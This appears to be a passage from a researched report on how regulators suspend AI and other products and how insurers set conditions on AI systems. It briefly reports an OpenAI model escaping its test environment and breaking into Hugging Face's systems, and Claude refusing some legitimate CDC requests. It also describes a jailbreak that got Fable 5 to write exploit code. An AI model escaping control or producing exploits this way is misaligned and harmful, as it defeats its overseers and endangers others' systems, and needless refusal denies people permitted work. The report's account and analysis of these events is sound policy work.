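| Tesla's product names | The licence to sell cars in California, December 2025 | That it had stopped using "Autopilot" in marketing | New wording, no suspension |
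| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Use by foreign nationals, June 2026 | Nothing specified in public; in practice, a new classifier and promises to the government | Full return on 1 July |

### Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but struck her. The software mistook this for a side collision and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise cars normally pulled over after a crash, which is sensible in most cases because it clears the road.

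On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, mainly because it considered the cars unsafe and said Cruise had misrepresented their safety. The department said that Cruise had first shown it a video that ended before the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise later reported that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

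Cruise then stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after a collision like this one. Cruise estimated that the old software would have caused a similar crash, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

The engineers had fixed the fault about five weeks after the crash, but the department did not reinstate the permits. It had given Cruise a list of steps towards reinstatement that outsiders could not see. A software update also could not resolve the second reason for the suspension, because it could not show that the company would be candid after another crash.

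Cruise's fines over the incident were small next to the more than $10 billion GM had put into the business. It paid $112,500 to the state's utilities commission, $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator and $500,000 in a criminal case over a false report. Cruise earned little from fares, so the suspension hurt it mainly through delay, while its rival Waymo kept carrying passengers in the same city. Cruise resumed some driving with human supervisors in 2024. That December GM stopped funding the taxis, citing the time and money they still needed and growing competition. Cruise never resumed its driverless service, so the corrected software was never used to protect passengers.

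### Tesla's Autosteer recall

A recall need not interrupt a business. Autosteer, part of Tesla's Autopilot, keeps a car in its lane while the driver remains responsible. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Autopilot crashes in 2021. In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars with Autosteer, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, although it disagreed with the agency's analysis. Tesla sent the fix over the internet, so owners kept driving and the company kept selling cars. Garage visits, even at $100 per car, would have cost about $203 million.

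The update made warnings more prominent and Autosteer simpler to switch on and off. It added checks for drivers who used Autosteer off the highway or near traffic lights, and it temporarily locked out those who repeatedly failed to pay attention. It did not restrict Autosteer to the roads Tesla had designed it for, which the claimants in *Benavides v. Tesla* argued Tesla should have done.

NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes and finding at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part. The same day, it opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It had counted 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, and it noted that owners had to opt in to part of the fix and could easily reverse it. Consumer Reports, a product-testing organization, had found that drivers could still use Autosteer with the cabin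 camera covered.

Twenty crashes do not establish that the update failed. NHTSA would need to know how many miles drivers covered with Autosteer before and after the update. Tesla holds that data, so the agency demanded records from the company. By then two million drivers were already relying on the fix, whereas the FAA demanded its evidence before the 737 MAX could carry passengers again.

### Tesla's product names

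California's Department of Motor Vehicles also licenses companies to make and sell cars. In 2022 it accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", because both systems need constant supervision. An administrative judge agreed after a hearing in 2025 and proposed suspending Tesla's licences for 30 days. That December the department accepted the finding but put the suspension of the manufacturing licence on hold. It gave Tesla 60 days to correct its use of "Autopilot" and avoid the sales suspension.

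California accounts for about a third of Tesla's American sales. Tesla fought the case for more than three years, but in February 2026 the department announced that the company had complied and would keep its licence. Tesla had already renamed the more advanced system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and it then stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state. It has since sued to overturn the finding.

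Because the case concerned advertising, the department did not ask Tesla to change its software, and the cars drove as before. In January 2026 Tesla chose on its own to stop including Autosteer as standard on new cars in the United States and Canada, which gave buyers a reason to pay for a Full Self-Driving subscription.

The added word "Supervised" is a disclaimer, but it may still prevent some crashes because names affect what drivers think they can do. In a 2019 Insurance Institute for Highway Safety survey, 48 percent of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called Autopilot, compared with 33 percent or less for each of four rival product names. The department could also check compliance just by reading Tesla's advertisements.

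### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers that blocked dangerous requests. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

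The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's account from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or pull the model. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same things. It later said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

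Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave another reason in the official letter. He wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to another report in Dawn.

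The models returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place", as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier against the reported technique. It blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases and passes the blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also says the new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

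A 1 percent failure rate still matters because a persistent attacker can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Anthropic says the few responses that get through lack the detail a cyberattacker would need, and that it also looks for patterns of misuse across conversations. The government thus accepted a failure rate for one narrow technique, which the Amsterdam court did not do for Grok.

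The government never published a standard for the models' return. In Lutnick's letter of 30 June, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks its promises or circumstances change, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. This right has no end date, so Anthropic has a reason to keep its safeguards strong. But the promises contain no measurable target, and the company cannot know in advance which jailbreak would bring the controls back.

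Anthropic argued that if the government pulled every model with a narrow jailbreak, nobody could release a new one. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale that would rate jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort an attacker needs to use them, and how easily someone could find them. A regulator could use such a scale to set a threshold, as the FAA did with its 5.5 degrees. However, the scale would be applied to models made by the companies drafting it.

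### Whether using a model is an export

The legal basis for the June order is doubtful. Commerce sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence to export something. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chip technology to China, according to Just Security. In the Anthropic letter, the department also relied on a 2018 law that allows controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

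The main question is whether someone abroad who gets an answer from Fable 5 has received an export. American rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a chatbot user receives no such release, because the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. The Commerce Department has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

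The Commerce Department could answer that users can copy a model's abilities by asking it a vast number of questions and training another model on the replies. But under the department's rules, merely potential access to technology is not a release. The rule on transfers to foreigners inside the country also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, although skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

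Rozenshtein considers the order at least plausible. Export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of Fable 5's answers might qualify if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any dangerous answers, which weakens this theory. It also cited a rule about military intelligence users from a short list of countries, yet applied to all foreigners. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", as quoted in Gizmodo.

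A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, which probably left a court little to decide. Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated. Meanwhile, it was earning nothing from its two newest models, and even a successful lawsuit could have taken months. A suspension can therefore force a company to redesign its system even if a court might strike down the order. The company can also lose sales and users over a fault that a judge would have thought too minor to justify the order.

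### A blacklisting over two safeguards

The power to cut a company off can also be used to pressure it to drop safeguards. American defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, under contracts that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic then gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

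On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company and designated it a supply chain risk. To avoid exclusion, Anthropic would have had to drop a safeguard rather than add one.

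Anthropic sued, and in March Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco temporarily blocked these measures. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) leaves the department free to stop using Anthropic's products and switch to other suppliers. In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures it was meant to justify. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic could secretly access its models after the military had installed them, which turned out to be false. The two limits were only contract terms, which the company had no technical means of enforcing.

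The government also cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The CDC had been using the general commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident does show that safeguards built for the public can hinder legitimate government work.

Hegseth had also designated the company under a second law, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., could review that designation. The court declined to suspend it in April, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported, and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The law refers to the risk that someone may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that this required bad intent, but the majority disagreed and looked at "what Anthropic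 does, not why", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique by a technology industry association. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

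One designation is therefore unlawful while the other stands. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

Anthropic kept both limits, so the designation has not changed its product. It may influence other developers more. The majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions could make it unreliable in military operations, which gives companies that want defence contracts a reason to build in fewer restrictions. *US court suspends Pentagon sanctions against Anthropic* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department after the dispute.

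### Recall powers in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act distinguishes withdrawal, which keeps a system from reaching new customers, from recall, which means taking back or disabling systems already in use. Under Article 79, national authorities can examine a system that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. If it breaks the rules, they can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days at most. If the company does nothing, they can ban or recall the system themselves. Article 82 lets them require action on a system that follows the rules but is still dangerous.

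These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, but authorities have few specific requirements to enforce for now because the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

The European Commission holds this power over general-purpose models such as Fable 5. Since the same date, it has been able to ask a developer under Article 93 to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine. The Commission can first hold formal talks with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers legally binding. That resembles how Anthropic's models returned in June, except that the Commission would follow a published procedure and the developer could challenge its decision in the EU's courts.

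The Act says much less about how a model can return to use. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 AI laws and other governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements for stopping a system, and none fully explained when operation could resume. The company and the regulator would probably have to negotiate this during the suspension, when the company is losing money and has the least bargaining power.

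### Approval before release

The United States has no comparable law. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government early access to powerful models, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026). The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. Perez notes that later that month OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest and without a legal order.

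By early December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reported that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

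If AI systems required approval, a company would have to prove its system was safe before the first sale, just as a new aircraft design needs certification before it carries passengers. A refusal would cost the company future income, but customers would not lose a tool they already depended on. The company would also have a strong reason to build safeguards early, since each week of delay would postpone its revenue.

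But approval would not have prevented the June dispute. The government had reportedly tested and approved Fable 5, and the order came three days after its release. Outsiders will keep finding faults that evaluators missed, so a regulator would also need the power to suspend a released model, as the FAA can ground a certified plane. If the regulator could block models but had no binding standards, as under the FRONTIER Act, a company could have to work out during a suspension what would end it, as Anthropic did in June.

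## Insurance conditions

An insurer can set conditions by contract before anything has gone wrong, whereas a government needs a law to suspend a product. Because the insurer agrees to pay damages that a company may later owe, it has a reason to ask how the company's systems work and to charge higher premiums for dangerous ones. Whether this changes the engineering depends largely on whether the insurer can check the answers and whether the company can buy cover from another insurer that asks fewer questions.

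### From the application form to the claim

Suppose a retailer wants insurance for an AI agent (a program that takes actions as well as answering questions) that can issue refunds. The insurer might ask on the application form whether a person approves the refunds, who has tested the agent and how long the retailer keeps its logs. If nobody has tested the agent, the question is sometimes enough to make a manager arrange a test. The insurer can also offer cover only if the software limits each refund to, say, $200. It can charge a lower premium if the refund limit is lower, exclude certain losses and send an auditor during the year.

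If a company gives its insurer false answers, the insurer can refuse to pay. International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, told the insurer Travelers that it protected administrators' accounts with multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. After a ransomware attack in May 2022, Travelers found that the company used MFA only on its firewall. Travelers sued that July, and within weeks the company agreed to cancel the policy as if it had never existed. Cases like this give managers a reason to check their answers with engineers before signing. But the refusal comes after the harm, and customers who also suffered losses may lose the insurance money that would have compensated them.

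Insurers also have to know what to ask, and few yet do. In 2025, the association of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, surveyed 144 participants and found that they collected little data on their customers' use of AI, as Allen (2026) reports in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while in a separate survey only one business in five reported mature controls over autonomous agents. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) compare the two figures in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. They concede that underwriters may have picked the better customers, but doubt that this explains the whole gap.

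### What an AI policy demands

The most detailed conditions come from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco startup that publishes a standard called AIUC-1 and arranges insurance for agents. In an interview with Fortune (2025), its chief executive, Rune Kvist, compared this approach to car crash tests, which independent bodies run instead of the manufacturers. The table lists some of the main controls, as described by the consultancy CompliancePoint, the testing company LatticeFlow AI, Trout and colleagues, and ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds both the certificate and the insurance.

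| Control | What the company must have | Outside test |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | Filters that check answers against source documents, and citations for users | Yes, with a pass mark |
| Use of tools | Technical limits that stop the agent from taking unauthorized actions or opening restricted data | Yes, at least every three months |
| Attacks | Defences against jailbreaks and against instructions hidden in material the agent reads | Yes |
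| Harmful answers | Safeguards against high-risk advice, offensive content and similar output | Yes |
| Alerts | A system that flags high-risk answers for "timely" human review | None specified |
| Monitoring | Continuous checks across every category of risk, and a way for staff to step in | None specified |
| Failure plans | Written plans for privacy breaches and harmful answers, with a named person responsible | None specified |

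The first four rows resemble the dated test from the hypothetical chatbot order, and an engineer could start work on them at once. The word "timely" in the fifth leaves as much room for argument as "reasonably designed" did in the LabMD order. Other AI standards are looser still. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, does not mention invented answers, according to Trout and colleagues, and only tells organizations to define and document how they verify their systems. An advantage of this looseness is that ISO 42001 can stay in force for years, whereas AIUC revises its standard every quarter.

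On a podcast, Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, AIUC and one of its auditors said that an AIUC-1 certificate is based on thousands of simulated attacks, a code review, and written policies. By the earlier calculation, 3,000 simulated attacks without a failure would support a failure rate below one in a thousand, but only for similar attacks. The result also applies only to the agent tested, with its particular tools and underlying model. If the company changes the model a week after the test, customers may rely on the result for the old system for up to three months.

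AIUC writes the standard, profits when companies seek certification, and arranges the insurance that makes the certificate attractive. There was a similar conflict of interest before 2008, when companies paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the ratings were too generous. AIUC's founders answer that claims against badly tested agents would cost their own business money. That is reassuring only to the extent that AIUC bears those losses rather than passing most of them to the insurers behind it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* has the same conflict of interest because its lead author works for AIUC, though its comparison of standards discloses this and lists the drawbacks of AIUC-1.

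Munich Re, a large German insurer of other insurers, takes a simpler approach with aiSure, which it has sold since 2018. It agrees with the customer on a measure of performance, such as an error rate, and pays if the system falls short. Allen reports, for example, that it covers an AI tool for screening mortgages after evaluating the tool itself.

Suppose an insurance policy guarantees that a lender's tool will make errors in at most 2 percent of applications, and each extra error costs the lender $500. If the tool makes errors in 3 percent of 10,000 applications, the insurer pays $50,000 for the 100 extra errors. The contract has to specify how many decisions the parties will check and who decides what counts as an error. If they check only 500, a tool with a true error rate of 2 percent will still show a rate of 3 percent or more about one time in twelve. A policy like this gives engineers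 an error rate to maintain and gives the insurer a reason to refuse a system it cannot measure.

Armilla, which designs policies backed by Lloyd's insurers, also covers underperformance, along with invented answers and breaches of regulations, for up to $25 million per customer. When it launched its product in 2025, its chief executive said that Armilla first assesses a model and then pays if the model gets worse. A chatbot that had always been wrong one time in twenty would therefore not trigger a payment by making another mistake. If Air Canada had held such a policy, one wrong answer about bereavement fares would not have been enough to claim. The airline would have had to show that the chatbot had performed below the agreed level, which would have required tests from before and after the mistake.

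### Insurers leaving and entering

Most companies have no such policy. When their AI systems cause harm, they rely on older policies that don't mention AI, which insurers call silent coverage. Trout and colleagues put more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in this category as of March 2026. The law firm Jones Day (2026) lists several of these policies that may still pay. For instance, cyber insurance might cover a data breach, and directors' liability insurance might cover a lawsuit by shareholders who say the company exaggerated its AI.

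Insurers have begun to close that gap with exclusions. Many American general liability policies use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three optional exclusions for generative AI that the office has offered since January 2026.

| Form | What it removes |
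|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in the separate part that covers a company's products and finished work |

The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Under that definition, if a toy maker's chatbot drafts assembly instructions that leave out a warning and a child gets hurt, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI. It is less clear whether a factory camera that labels parts "pass" or "fail" creates responses. The insurer W.R. Berkley has a broader exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which it could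 cite even if the claimant were wrong about AI being involved.

Allen reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators have approved over 80 percent of the requests. AIG obtained permission but said it had no current plan to use it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who represents clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that broad exclusions could make policies harder to sell and that some insurers may prefer to charge extra. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) still described most insurers as silent on AI. Customers might also miss a change in their cover, because insurers can narrow it through definitions or application questions as well as explicit exclusions, as the law firm Fenwick points out.

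Autonomous agents have created new uncertainty about what insurance covers. In July 2026, during a test with its safeguards switched off, an OpenAI model escaped its sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Security chiefs who reviewed the incident advised companies to check how their insurance policies define "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover damage by an agent acting on its own. Verisk was already drafting exclusions for agents.

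An exclusion removes coverage and sets no condition that engineers could meet to restore it. The retailer with the refund agent pays for its own losses whether it limits refunds to $200 or sets no limit. It may take more care because its own money is at risk, but no insurer inspects the agent or rewards the retailer for limiting refunds.

New sellers are filling part of the gap. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026, and the startup Testudo has sold cover for generative AI lawsuits since January. AIUC offers up to $50 million per customer. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026), the startup Harbor plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk. If that works, the controls an insurer requires would be built into Harbor's software, so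 Harbor would not need to ask whether the customer had installed them.

Some of the cover still excludes the companies that need it most. In 2024 the insurer AXA XL launched an AI extension that protects companies that build or run their own generative models, but not those that use services such as ChatGPT. An underwriter can inspect a model that the customer controls, but a small business that uses someone else's model cannot answer the underwriter's questions about it.

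Law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the alarm is overdone. They argued in May 2026 that older policies already pay some AI claims and that a dedicated market will grow as the cyber insurance market did. The new products partly support their view, though $50 million of coverage would pay only about a fifth of the Tesla verdict.

### How the largest laboratories cover themselves

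The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of insurance cover for AI risks. One award the size of the Tesla verdict would use up four-fifths of it. Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion settlement with authors from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by its only customer. A captive can set money aside systematically and buy some protection from other insurers, but it can't examine the laboratory independently because the laboratory owns it.

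The laboratories also limit what they owe their business customers. OpenAI's standard terms cap its total liability to a customer at what that customer paid in the previous twelve months, and Anthropic's are comparable, according to Allen. The clinic from the earlier example, which pays $3,000 a month for a counselling chatbot, could recover at most $36,000 towards a $50 million judgment. The main exception is for intellectual property claims, against which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft promise to defend customers. Under these terms, the clinic needs insurance for the behaviour of a model it cannot change.

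### Why a lower premium rarely pays for a safeguard

The company in the earlier example causes $100 million of harm a year but expects to pay for only a tenth of it, or $10 million. An insurer taking on this liability must also cover its staff, capital and profit. If that adds 30 percent, the premium is $13 million. The $30 million safeguard would halve the injuries and cut the premium to $6.5 million. The company would spend $30 million to save $6.5 million, so it declines the safeguard.

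The insurer bases its premium on what courts make companies pay, so it has no reason to charge for the other $90 million of harm. Its markup slightly strengthens the incentive to add the safeguard, which would save the company only $5 million without insurance. But this assumes that the insurer can verify the safeguard and passes on the whole saving. If it offers a flat discount of 20 percent, the company saves $2.6 million, and if it cannot tell whether the safeguard works, the company saves nothing.

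With the markup, the safeguard pays for itself once expected liability reaches about $46 million (30 ÷ 0.65). In this example, 46 percent of injuries would have to lead to payment, compared with 60 percent without insurance.

Customers can change the result by requiring a certificate. Suppose customers who bring in $40 million of yearly profit refuse to buy from a supplier without one, and the certificate requires the safeguard. The supplier then loses more by refusing to add the safeguard than the safeguard costs. This may be the strongest practical argument for standards such as AIUC-1. AIUC-1's promoters claim that its audit report, roughly 100 pages long, replaces about 70 percent of the questions that business customers send to suppliers. A sales manager is more likely to fight for a budget for these reasons than to get a cheaper premium.

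A law can also require companies to buy liability insurance. This matters most for companies that couldn't pay for the harm they cause. A company with $20 million in assets and $100 million in expected liability would never voluntarily pay a $130 million premium, because bankruptcy would cost it less. If it can't operate without full insurance, it has to pay for the expected harm in advance. The table compares yearly costs in the four situations.

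| Situation | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, one injury in ten leads to payment | $10m | $35m | No safeguard |
| Insurance, one injury in ten leads to payment | $13m | $36.5m | No safeguard |
| The same, but customers worth $40m insist on the safeguard | $53m | $36.5m | Safeguard |
| Compulsory full cover, every injury leads to payment | $130m | $95m | Safeguard |

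A small company may be unable to afford even the $95 million, and compulsory cover would then force it to close. That may be the right result for a product that does so much harm, but a premium can also be high because the insurer knows too little about the risk. In the last row, compulsory cover ensures that there is money to pay victims, and the assumption that every victim recovers damages makes the premium reflect the harm. If victims still cannot prove their cases, the company remains in the second row even with compulsory cover.

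Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. Many states also bar insurers from denying an injured stranger's claim because the driver gave false answers, which solves the problem that the Travelers case raises for victims. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) proposes insurance for AI legal advice, with premiums based on each service's measured performance and set procedures for compensation. Those procedures would matter as much as the premiums, since people who use a chatbot because they cannot afford a lawyer are unlikely to sue over bad advice. The proposal has not been tried in practice.

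Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants governments to require AI developers to carry liability insurance, as they do for nuclear power. The obstacle is the limited supply of insurance. If OpenAI could find only $300 million of cover, a $5 billion requirement would act as a ban until insurers or governments provided more.

### Can insurers act as regulators?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the case for insurers as regulators in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). An insurer sees claims from thousands of companies, so it may know more about accidents than any one of them, and sometimes more than a government agency. Unlike an agency, it loses money if it judges a risk wrongly. Competition should push it to learn which precautions work, so that it can offer careful customers a lower price than its rivals can.

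Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers can make their customers safer but seldom have enough reason to. If one insurer pays for research into a safer design, its rivals can copy the advice without sharing the cost. Inspections are expensive, and a customer who dislikes them can leave. An insurer can also profit from dangerous customers by charging them enough, and its premiums eventually shrink as customers become safer. Insurers also have little interest in preventing harm that no policy covers.

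An insurer should do better when it can check a safeguard cheaply, when customers cannot easily go elsewhere, and when insurers share what they learn. The disagreement is mostly about how often these conditions occur. The records of cyber insurance and anaesthesia can be compared.

### Cyber insurance and multi-factor authentication

Cyber insurance dates from the late 1990s, but for most of its history insurers required little of their customers. After ransomware losses rose sharply around 2020, insurers raised prices, and many began to refuse customers without multi-factor authentication (MFA), which security specialists had recommended for years. Trout and colleagues argue that requiring MFA earlier could have made the ransomware surge less severe. They blame competition for the delay, because an underwriter who insisted on MFA could lose customers to one who did not.

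Microsoft researchers reported in 2023 that MFA cut the risk of an account break-in by about 99 percent, but the benefit to a whole company looks much smaller. That year the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared customers' questionnaires with their claims and found that those with MFA on all critical access were about 1.4 times less likely to suffer an incident. An attacker blocked by MFA can still exploit an unpatched server, and some customers may have overstated their protection, as International Control Services did.

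Insurers' results also improved, but this doesn't prove that their conditions worked. American insurers paid out about 66 percent of cyber premiums in claims in 2021 and about 45 percent in 2022. Premiums grew by about half in that year, which would lower the ratio to 44 percent if losses stayed the same. Total losses therefore barely changed, and higher prices alone could explain the better ratio. Insurers sold more protection, so stable losses may still be an achievement, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine also disrupted ransomware gangs that year. Technology companies were spreading MFA as well. Google turned on its version for more than 150 million users in 2021, with no insurer involved, and reported that break-ins among them fell by half.

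Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced security requirements inconsistently, and arguably helped to finance ransomware by reimbursing ransoms. Once losses had frightened all insurers at the same time, they probably did speed up the adoption of one safeguard that others had invented.

Insurers cannot simply reuse their cyber-security checklist for AI. Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*) that standard cyber controls did not help in 92 percent of AI incidents. Her company offers insurers evidence about AI risk, so she has an interest in the figure, but the logic is sound. Multi-factor authentication does nothing about an agent that has a valid login and misunderstands its instructions.

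### Anaesthesia in the 1980s

People who want insurers to make AI safer often cite anaesthesia. In response to rising malpractice premiums, American anaesthetists and insurers began in the mid-1980s to pool closed claim files and study what had gone wrong. Insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25 percent for doctors who adopted the recommended practices. Trout and colleagues report that deaths from anaesthesia fell from one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Over the same period, the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56 to 32 percent.

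The best early data come from Harvard's teaching hospitals, which jointly owned their malpractice insurer, so a laxer insurer could not lure them away. In 1985 they adopted a minimum standard that kept an anaesthetist in the room throughout and required continuous checks on breathing and circulation. John Eichhorn, one of the anaesthetists involved, later counted serious accidents among about a million relatively healthy patients. He found ten in 757,000 operations before the standard (one in 75,700) and one in 244,000 afterwards, a fall of about two-thirds in the accident rate.

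Eleven accidents are too few to show whether the standard made a difference. If it had made no difference and the accidents had fallen at random among the million operations, the chance of at most one in the later group would still have been about 21 percent.

Later evidence about the monitoring devices is more mixed than the story suggests. In 1993 a Danish trial randomly assigned 20,802 patients to surgery with or without a pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood. Doctors with the device noticed low oxygen 19 times as often, but the two groups had similar rates of complications and death. At one anaesthetic death per 10,000 patients, the researchers could expect only about one in each group, so the trial could not rule out that oximeters save lives. In 2006 the claims project's researchers found that the falling share of deaths and brain damage seemed unrelated to the spread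 of the new monitors. However, breathing problems caused a smaller share of accidents once the monitors arrived.

Anaesthetists also got better drugs and training in the same period, and a 1982 television documentary had alarmed the public about deaths under anaesthesia. Even the tenfold fall in deaths is uncertain, because studies count different things. Robert Lagasse's *Anesthesia Safety: Model or Myth?* (2002) found about one death in 13,000 operations at two groups of hospitals, far above the rate usually claimed at the time.

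The record partly supports both sides. Doctors devised the practices, as Abraham and Schwarcz would expect, but their insurers supplied accident files that no single hospital had and then paid people to act on them. The hospitals that led the way also had favourable conditions, since they could check the practices cheaply and owned the insurer.

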